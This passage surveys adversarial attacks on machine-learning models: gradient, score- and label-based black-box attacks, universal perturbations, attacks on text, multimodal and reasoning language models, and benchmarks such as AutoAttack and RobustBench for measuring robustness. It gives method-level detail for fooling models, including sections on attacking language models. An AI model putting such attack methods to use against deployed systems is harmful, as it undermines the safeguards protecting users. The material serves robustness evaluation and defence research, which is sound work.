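The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is positive until the target class has the highest logit, then becomes zero, after which the search only has to shrink δ. The constant c sets the trade-off between the two terms. The search never reaches an error if c is too small. If c is too large, the first term has almost no effect on the early steps, which move towards the nearest easy error. The best choice is usually the smallest c that succeeds, which the attack finds by binary search. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack sets it to (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searches over w, which can take any value.

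This objective also needs a suitable loss. Along a straight line from an image to an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability follows an S-shaped curve. Carlini and Wagner measured an average cross-entropy gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. On MNIST with random targets, perturbations averaged 4.35 in length with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit difference.

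The thorough search found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, with an average ℓ2 length of 0.17 instead of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 instead of 0.91 on ImageNet. Saving an image can erase such small changes by rounding pixel values to whole numbers, so Carlini and Wagner rounded the results and, where necessary, adjusted single pixels until the attack worked again. Their tests of different objectives used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes per image, although the search usually came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps.

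Later attacks avoid the search over c. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes FAB, which takes steps like DeepFool's but biases them towards the original image. Each iteration uses two forward passes and one backward pass. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) takes projected gradient steps while adjusting the perturbation budget. When the current point fools the model, FMN shrinks the budget towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and otherwise expands it. These adjustments become smaller over time, so the search settles near the boundary.

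In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran FMN and six similar methods for 500 steps each, using at most 1,000 passes per method. Carlini and Wagner's tests had used 400,000. No method was best for every norm. When Scionis and colleagues divided 4,000 passes among the methods to get the best combined result, FMN received 800 for ℓ∞ but none for ℓ2. They also adapted APGD to change its perturbation budget in the same way as FMN.

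### How a search fails unnoticed

If a model still classifies an image correctly after a gradient attack, the model may be robust or the attack may have failed. Pintor and colleagues list six ways a gradient attack can go wrong, with a check for each.

| Failure | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The input gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | Use logits, or approximate the faulty stage |
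| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average over many random points |
| Lost success | The last point is classified correctly, but an earlier one was not | Keep the best point |
| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps, or larger ones |
| Wrong model | The example fools the simplified model under attack but not the real one | Include every stage of the real model |
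| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The first two checks need only ten images and come before the main attack. The last check is useful because, without a limit on the perturbation, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so an error certainly exists.

On the two-input classifier, PGD finds a misclassified point at step three. If it stops after step four and returns its last point, which is classified correctly, it reports a failure. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks.

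They also repaired several published evaluations, using 100 test images for each. Defensive distillation had a robust accuracy of 95% when the gradients rounded to zero, but only 1% when the attack used logits. For an ensemble of networks, raising the PGD steps from 10 to 100 reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. Another defence's robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 50 and scaled each gradient to a standard length. Without this scaling, the tiny gradients had made each step far too short.

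Some stages of a model have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a small change to a number before rounding usually doesn't change the result. The original evaluation of a JPEG defence therefore attacked the network without the compression, in the hope that the examples would still work with it. The same approach gave a robust accuracy of 74% on a version of the defence that also distorts its output scores. Pintor and colleagues instead ran the real compression in the forward pass and treated it as leaving the image unchanged in the backward pass. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works here because the compressed image is close to the original. Together with a stronger attack, it lowered the robust accuracy to 1%.

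None of the checks raised an alarm for a correctly tested, adversarially trained model with a robust accuracy of 48%. The dead-end check raised one for all six of the other robust models the researchers examined, because APGD failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on the perturbation size. The researchers call these evaluations unreliable. The check shows that the search got stuck, but not that a misclassified input exists within 8/255.

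A search's loss curve can also be a misleading way to judge it. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST. The attack took 20 steps of size ε/4. It started from three random points to measure robust accuracy, and once from each of 3,000 correctly classified images to record the steps.

| Training | Unchanged images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
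|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

In attacks at ε = 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440. This is expected, because they are almost equally robust at that ε. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but compares these losses with robust accuracy at ε = 0.2, where the networks differ by 60 points.

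The gradient directions are better evidence for his view. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, although the two had similar robust accuracy under the same attack. Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the networks most clearly. This is unsurprising, because robust accuracy counts only the images that go through all 20 steps without an error. The timing could still help an attacker, because if many images fail only in the last few steps, 20 steps are probably too few.

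Even a long search on a smooth loss surface can miss adversarial examples. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) examines four CIFAR-10 images on which PGD failed after 20 restarts of 200 steps. An attack that targeted several wrong classes, one at a time, fooled the model on all four. The loss around these images was fairly smooth, but over much of the permitted region its slope led PGD in the wrong direction, so restarting from another random point usually led to the same place.

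## Searching without gradients and over text

Backpropagation requires the model's weights, so a black-box attacker has to search another way. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 59 black-box attacks of three types. Transfer attacks find the perturbation on a different model, score-based attacks use the probabilities or logits that the target returns, and decision-based attacks use only its predicted label.

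### Attacking a substitute

Because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, the attacker can work on a substitute trained on the target's own answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this for handwritten digits:

1. Collect a few images, for example ten of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the substitute, such as a convolutional network.
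3. Ask the target to label every image.
4. Train the substitute on those labels.
5. Make a new image from each old one by taking a signed gradient step on the substitute, then return to step 3.

Step 5 doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images lie in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, so their labels are the most informative about the decision boundary. Images of random noise were useless for training. When the attackers ran a white-box attack on the finished substitute, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%.

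*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) repeated the method on CIFAR-10, a harder case than digits, with a substitute of the same design as the target. FGSM examples caused an error 76.1% of the time, but only with a perturbation budget of 0.4, nearly 13 times the usual 8/255. They produced the attacker's chosen wrong class just 11.5% of the time.

An attacker who can download a well-trained network doesn't need to build a substitute. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other ImageNet models. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer.

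| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| The same, averaging gradients at nearby points | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |

Success on the substitute does not reliably predict success on other networks. Ten plain gradient steps fool a ResNet-50 substitute almost every time but transfer worse than a single step, probably because the longer search fits the perturbation to quirks of that one network. Momentum and averaging reduce some of this overfitting. Carlini and Wagner suggested pushing the example well past the substitute's decision boundary, also to improve transfer.

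An adversarially trained model in the benchmark had an error rate of about 40% under nearly every attack, regardless of how well the attack transferred to other models. That rate includes any errors the model would have made on the unaltered images, and much of it may therefore not be due to the attacks.

Transfer also depends on how similar the two models are. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates of 91.1 to 93.4% between different vision transformers. Rates between convolutional networks varied much more from pair to pair.

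### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can measure slopes directly. Chen and colleagues' attack, ZOO (for "zeroth order optimization"), raises one input value by a tiny amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

slope for value i ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per value. One gradient for an image with 150,528 values therefore takes 301,056 queries, and an attack of 100 steps takes about 30 million. A white-box attacker gets the same gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

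At a commercial price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018–2019, estimating one gradient would cost about $720 and 100 steps about $72,000. At a commercial limit of 1,800 queries a minute in the same period, one gradient would take 2.8 hours and 100 steps nearly 12 days.

ZOO estimates the gradient for 128 values at a time and updates only those. For large images, it searches for a small perturbation, 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it, which reduces the number of unknowns to 3,072. With these shortcuts, Chen and colleagues fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images, using at most 384,000 queries per image. The perturbations were about three times as long as those of the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack. Getting one difficult picture of a bagel classified as a "grand piano" took about 3.9 million queries.

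Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured slopes along random directions instead, using a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). Each direction u is a list of random numbers, one for every value in the image. For n directions, the estimate is

g = (1/2nσ) Σ [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] u,

where P is the probability of the class the attacker wants and σ sets the size of the test step. A direction that raises P gets a positive weight, and one that lowers it gets a negative weight. The attacker then uses g in place of the true gradient in PGD.

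A linear score with slopes of equal size shows why this helps. Suppose the attacker has 100 queries, enough to measure 50 slopes on an image with 150,528 values. If they measure one value at a time, they can set 50 values correctly, which shifts the score by 0.03% of the largest possible amount. If they measure along 50 random directions instead, the signed step changes every value and gets about 50.7% of them right. This shifts the score by 1.5% of the largest possible amount, 44 times as much with the same number of queries.

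With a perturbation budget of 0.05, NES made Inception v3 misclassify 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images as randomly chosen classes, using a median of 11,550 queries. Estimating a single gradient for this network one coordinate at a time would take 536,406 queries. When the network returned only its top label and that label's probability, the success rate was 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624 queries. *NATTACK* (2019) found that NES was less reliable on some networks than others, probably because its gradient estimates are unstable when the network's output isn't smooth.

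### Trying random squares

Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which makes a random change, keeps it if it helps and otherwise discards it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour value by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the perturbation throughout the square to +ε or −ε.
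3. Query the model, and keep the new square if the margin has fallen.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the answer is wrong.

On a 224 by 224 image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and the last are 3. The change to each pixel value stays at the maximum the budget allows, except where that would take the value outside the valid range. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters look at small blocks of neighbouring pixels, because a solid square fills more of these blocks than the same number of scattered pixels. On a ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with scattered pixels.

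With a limit of 10,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.05, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on practically none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The median number of queries was 24 for Inception v3, 11 for ResNet-50 and 1 for VGG-16, so the initial stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images.

Square Attack only compares scores, so it also works where gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, using an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. Its robust accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% under a single run of Square Attack. A black-box attack can therefore be worth running even when the evaluator has the weights.

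### Following the boundary with labels alone

A label carries much less information than a score, since it usually stays the same after a small change. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, get round this by working backwards. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets "wrong", such as random noise, and moves it towards the original:

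1. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
2. Take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if the model still gives a wrong answer. Otherwise go back.

If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half of the sideways steps stay on the wrong side. The attack shortens its steps when the share that stay there is far below half and lengthens them when it is near half or higher.

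On a ResNet-50, the attack by Brendel and colleagues produced perturbations with a median ℓ2 length of about 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the Carlini and Wagner attack at its default settings and 0.11 for DeepFool. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests, their attack did much better than DeepFool, so the default settings probably held it back here. Brendel and colleagues' attack needed 1.2 million forward passes per image, while the Carlini and Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Brendel and colleagues also broke defensive distillation, because their attack doesn't use the gradients that this defence makes vanish.

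The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round has three steps:

1. Blend the current image with the original, using binary search to find a point almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Query many random points very close to it. Add up the directions that give a wrong answer, subtract those that give the right one, and take the average.
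3. Move in the average direction, which leads away from the correct class, halving the step until the answer is wrong.

The second step works only near the boundary, because elsewhere every nearby point gets the same label. The attack uses 100 random points in the first round and more in later rounds. The table shows median ℓ2 distances for 100 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50.

| Queries per image | Boundary Attack, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | Boundary Attack, chosen class | HopSkipJump, chosen class |
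|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

For scale, changing every value in such an image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 12.2. HopSkipJump found smaller changes within 1,000 queries when any wrong class counted as success, but it needed far more queries when the attacker chose the class.

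### What the queries buy

The next table lists the ImageNet results. They are not directly comparable, because reaching a chosen class is much harder than causing any error, and the last two attacks look for the smallest perturbation instead of stopping at a fixed budget.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Result | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, ten steps with momentum | Nothing | Any error, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 57.9% succeed | 0 |
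| ZOO | All probabilities | Any error, small ℓ2 | 88.9% succeed | Up to 384,000 |
| NES | All probabilities | Chosen class, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 99.2% succeed | 11,550 (median) |
| Square Attack on Inception v3 | All probabilities | Any error, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 99.7% succeed | 24 (median) |
| NES, adapted to labels | Top label | Chosen class, ℓ∞ 0.05 | 90% succeed | 2.7 million (median) |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | Any error, smallest ℓ2 | Median length 0.12 | 1.2 million (average) |
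| HopSkipJump | Top label | Any error, smallest ℓ2 | Median length 0.84 | 20,000 |

The two NES rows are the most directly comparable because they share the same network, goal and budget. Hiding the probabilities multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200. To replace the probabilities, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to copies of the image and used the share that kept the target label as a stand-in for that label's probability. Later attacks need fewer queries, but the gap remains. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives figures of dozens of queries for strong score-based attacks and thousands for decision-based ones.

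The number of queries an attack needs also varies with the image and the model. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary took more queries, and that a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, were harder to attack than ResNet-50 or VGG-19. Some of the most efficient score-based attacks in their benchmark take candidate directions from a substitute model and test them with queries to the target.

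### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks run a new search for each image. A universal perturbation v is a single change that works on most images. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives two conditions: ‖v‖ must stay within the budget, and the label of x + v must differ from the label of x for at least a chosen share of images.

An attacker can build a universal perturbation v by going through a collection of images. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the attacker adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks v back to the size limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found nearly invisible universal perturbations for the leading image classifiers of the time. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that these perturbations changed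 about 80% of labels or more with a norm of 4% of the image's norm.

Such perturbations could not exist if the nearest boundary lay in an unrelated direction for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the boundaries around different images are geometrically correlated. Their perturbations also worked well on other networks, so an attacker could compute one in advance and add it to any picture without querying the target.

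### Why text is harder to search

An attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can change a pixel by 1/255. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The model has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but most such lists don't correspond to any token. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and the nearest other word, "fine", has (0.7, 0.5). A small gradient step might move "good" to (0.95, 0.25). No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "good", so the text doesn't change.

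In text, the attacker has to replace whole tokens. The attacker can still use the gradient to pick promising replacements, but the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The attacker therefore has to run the model on many candidates to find out which work. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable substitutes, there are 100 ways to change one word, but 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, versions of the whole sentence. Practical searches test a small fraction of these and usually keep the best change found so far.

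Distance is also a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed. Adding one word, "not", to a film review reverses its meaning, while replacing every word with a synonym may preserve it. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences. An attack on text therefore needs a separate test of meaning, such as a list of approved synonyms, a second model that scores similarity, or human readers. If the test is too lenient, some of the reported adversarial examples will be sentences whose correct label has changed.

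For models that write answers, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the output meets the attacker's goal. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents now design attack algorithms that outperform published human designs.

### Images and audio bring back small steps

A multimodal language model accepts pictures or sound as well as text. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors, which the language model processes together with the word embeddings. These vectors don't have to match the embedding of any token. Pixel values are close enough to continuous for gradient steps, and the gradient can be computed from the model's output back through the encoder to every pixel. An attacker with the weights can therefore use PGD again, limiting the change with a norm. Audio can be attacked in the same way, since one second of speech recorded at 16 kilohertz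 contains 16,000 adjustable values.

An attacker also has far more choices with an image than with text. At a budget of 8/255, each value in the image can take up to 17 settings, which gives up to about 615,000 bits for a 224 by 224 image, compared with 312 bits for 20 freely chosen tokens from a vocabulary of 50,304. Many of those choices may have little effect on the model's answer, so the ratio doesn't measure how much easier the attack is.

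Some newer models reason in continuous vectors instead of writing out intermediate steps. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested eight of these, some for text and some for images. Each lost at least 80% of its performance under attack, so a model with 50% accuracy would fall to 10% or less. Models that reason in words are vulnerable to similar attacks, so the result doesn't show that continuous reasoning is the cause.

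### Does a larger language model resist better?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined models of different sizes from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on tasks such as spam detection. Repeated rounds of training on attacked examples reduced the attack success rate to below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more computation in total, because each round required more. Where larger models started out more robust, they stayed ahead, but training did not widen the gap.

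*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), using an analysis fixed in advance, measured the total computation needed to bring attack success down to 10% and keep it there at the next check, while accuracy on unattacked inputs stayed within 2 points of its starting value. On logarithmic scales, this computation rose with a slope of 0.55 to 0.66, depending on which model size the fit left out, so a tenfold increase in scale would raise it 3.5 to 4.6 times. Larger models needed more total computation but less relative to their original training, so the two studies are consistent. No model reached the target when the training attack only tried random tokens, so the defender also needs computation for a strong search.

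Larger models also take more computation to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attack needs to succeed half of the time, instead of counting attempts. The increase with model size did not reflect a matching gain in robustness, since each attempt on a larger model takes more computation even if it is just as likely to work. Among the aligned versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, the most robust was the one trained only on example answers. Further training on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers made it less robust under all three attacks tested.

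### More computation at answer time

A reasoning model can also spend more computation on each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer before answering. They did no adversarial training for these tasks. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, but in some important cases extra reasoning did not help.

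Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But this assumed that the attacker couldn't see the intermediate reasoning. When it was visible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because each extra sentence is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants. If that chance were 0.1% per sentence, 100 sentences would give the attacker about a 10% chance of success and 1,000 would give about 63%, even if the final answer was always safe.

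Extra reasoning also seems to help more when the base model is already more robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found this pattern in its experiments, and model size did not explain it. The paper proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. If the pattern holds generally, longer reasoning adds to the effect of training on attacked examples but can't replace it.

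## Measuring robustness across a test set

An attack gives one result per image, and a benchmark has to turn thousands of these results into a single figure for the model. The usual rule is to count an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. Suppose two minimum-norm attacks on three correctly classified images find these perturbations, in units of 1/255:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Smaller of the two |
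|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 7 |

At a budget of 8/255, each attack fools the model on two of the three images, so each gives a robust accuracy of 33%. Together they fool it on all three, so the correct figure is 0%. Averaging the two attacks' scores would still give 33%.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein applied this rule in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. It has become the standard robustness test for image classifiers.

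| Component | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong class within the budget | 100 steps |
| APGD with a targeted DLR loss | Each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | The smallest perturbation that reaches each of those nine classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Any wrong class within the budget, using scores only | 5,000 queries |

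The attacks run in this order, and each runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. An image that survives all four requires nearly 10,000 forward and backward passes, so testing a robust model takes much more computation than testing a weak one.

Croce and Hein combined different kinds of attack because any one of them can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 89.5% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under targeted APGD. On another model, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.4%. Attacks with similar scores can also succeed on different images. A third model's robust accuracy was 29.7% under targeted APGD and 29.1% under FAB, but 26.9% under all four attacks together.

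AutoAttack was run on 49 models from published papers, all without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

### What RobustBench admits

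Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for RobustBench, and they accept only models that it can test reliably. A model has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero, which rules out models that round their inputs.
- It always gives the same output for the same input.
- It does not run an optimisation loop to produce its answer, because backpropagating through such a loop is very difficult or expensive.

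Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The organisers also require a public paper and the trained weights, and they run the test themselves. The weights can stay private. The organisers may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark its score as unverified.

The rules also exclude defences that might work. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network that starts each calculation from a random internal state. The network was tested with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages 20 gradients at each step, so the result is not directly comparable with leaderboard scores.

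AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for models that meet the conditions. RobustBench flags a result as potentially unreliable when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, which suggests that the gradients may be misleading. The organisers added this check because of one model whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once gave 7.4%. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and lists the lowest known robust accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure.

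*VanillaBench* counted 186 robust models on the leaderboards in 2026. Average robust accuracy was 53.4% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested with ℓ∞ changes and 76.4% for the 20 tested with ℓ2 changes. It was 32.1% for the 38 models on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes, and 46.7% for the 30 on ImageNet. The newest CIFAR-10 entries dated from 2024.

### Robustness at every budget

Each of these scores applies to a single perturbation budget. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the result for every budget instead. They plotted the share of errors, but most later work plots robust accuracy:

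ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε,

where d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify x, or 0 if the model already gets x wrong. The curve starts at the ordinary accuracy and can only fall as the budget grows. Like any robust accuracy estimated with attacks, a measured curve is an upper bound on the true one.

The table shows made-up robust accuracies for two models.

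| ℓ∞ budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 84% |
| 2/255 | 85% | 76% |
| 4/255 | 78% | 68% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 52% |
| 12/255 | 20% | 38% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 24% |

At the standard budget of 8/255, model A leads by 8 points. If the curves are straight between the listed budgets, they cross at about 9.2/255, and by 12/255 model B leads by 18 points. A leaderboard at 8/255 would rank A first without showing how quickly its robustness falls at slightly larger budgets.

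Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that the ranking of robust training methods for small CIFAR-10 networks depended on the perturbation budget. Of the four methods compared, adversarial training had the highest robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255 (62%) and the lowest at 8/255 (8%). Another method scored 57% and 27% at the same budgets. Of 22 papers on robustness from major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

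Training can also target a single budget. Risse and colleagues saw the curves of two networks change slope at about the budget used to train them. This may mean that training had pushed the decision boundary only just past that distance.

The shape of the curve can also depend on the norm. For a linear classifier, distances to the boundary in two different norms always have the same ratio, so changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. Göpfert and colleagues showed that this does not hold when the boundary is curved. They placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola, so all of them failed at the same ℓ2 budget, but in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms they failed at a range of budgets.

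### How close an attack comes to the best known result

Researchers can't compute the true curve for a large network, but they can compare an attack's results with the best results from many attacks. For each image, the attack frontier is the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in a pool has found. In the three-image example, the frontier is the last column (3, 5 and 7).

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, use the frontier to score attacks. Let A be the area under the robustness curve that an attack measures, and A* the area under the frontier's curve. Both areas stop at ε₀, the smallest budget at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches zero. The attack's optimality is

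(ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*),

where ρ(0) is the model's ordinary accuracy. The score is 1 if the attack matches the frontier on every image, and 0 if it finds nothing below ε₀.

The area under a curve is the average distance over all the images, so the score is easy to work out by hand. In the example, ρ(0) is 1, ε₀ is 7 and the frontier's average is 5. Attack 1's distance of 10 counts as 7, because the area is measured only up to ε₀. Its average is therefore 5.67, and its optimality is (7 − 5.67)/(7 − 5), or 67%. Attack 2 has an average of 6 and an optimality of 50%.

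Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They averaged each attack's optimality over several models. No attack reached 100%, and the best averages on CIFAR-10 were 97.6% for ℓ∞ and 92.9% for ℓ2.

Different implementations of the same attack could score very differently. For ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and a popular library's version scored about 26%. The library restarted the search five times by default, which used up the available passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet with ℓ∞ changes, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version, which used a different loss by default, scored 97%. An evaluation that names only the attack therefore omits details that can matter more than the choice of attack.

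### Choosing attacks under a query limit

Scionis and colleagues used the optimality score to build a set of attacks for each norm. They divided a fixed number of forward and backward passes per image among FMN, the six similar methods, and variants that start from random points or aim at particular wrong classes, using a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with no passes for any attack.
2. For each attack, calculate how much a larger share would raise the average optimality per extra pass.
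3. Make the best of these increases, then repeat until the limit is reached or nothing helps.

This may not find the best combination, but trying every combination would take far too long. The limits were 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, and each larger set extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest set and continue later.

Scionis and colleagues chose the sets using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Average optimality on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points. The table compares the largest set with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The last two columns show robust accuracy at each norm's standard budget, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

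| Norm | Mean optimality: AutoAttack | Mean optimality: new set | Models where the new set did at least as well over the whole curve | The same, at the standard budget | New set's mean robust accuracy, compared with AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

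The whole-curve comparison favours the new sets because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks that they use, and because AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time. To get a curve for AutoAttack, the researchers ran it at about ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. The comparison at the standard budget favours AutoAttack, which is designed for that task.

The ℓ2 result is convincing because the new set did well on both comparisons and needed only 4,000 passes to match or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 models. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-pass set. For ℓ∞, the norm that most evaluations use, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the standard budget. It also used fewer than 6,700 passes per image on average for every held-out model.

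Scionis and colleagues also ranked all 30 models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. In the ℓ∞ norm, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. But they found only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves crossed above the standard budget, so most of the ℓ∞ changes probably happened at smaller budgets. Some may also be noise. With 1,000 test images per model, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is enough to reorder closely matched models.

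### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

To avoid relying on one budget, Scionis and colleagues compare each model with a defence frontier, which uses the largest distance for each image among those the attacks found on all the models. The Defense Optimality Index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under the frontier's curve, which equals the model's average distance divided by the frontier's.

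The model in the three-image example has distances of 3, 5 and 7. Suppose a second model has distances of 6, 2 and 10 for the same images. The frontier is then 6, 5 and 10, with an average of 7. The first model scores 5/7, or 71%, and the second 6/7, or 86%.

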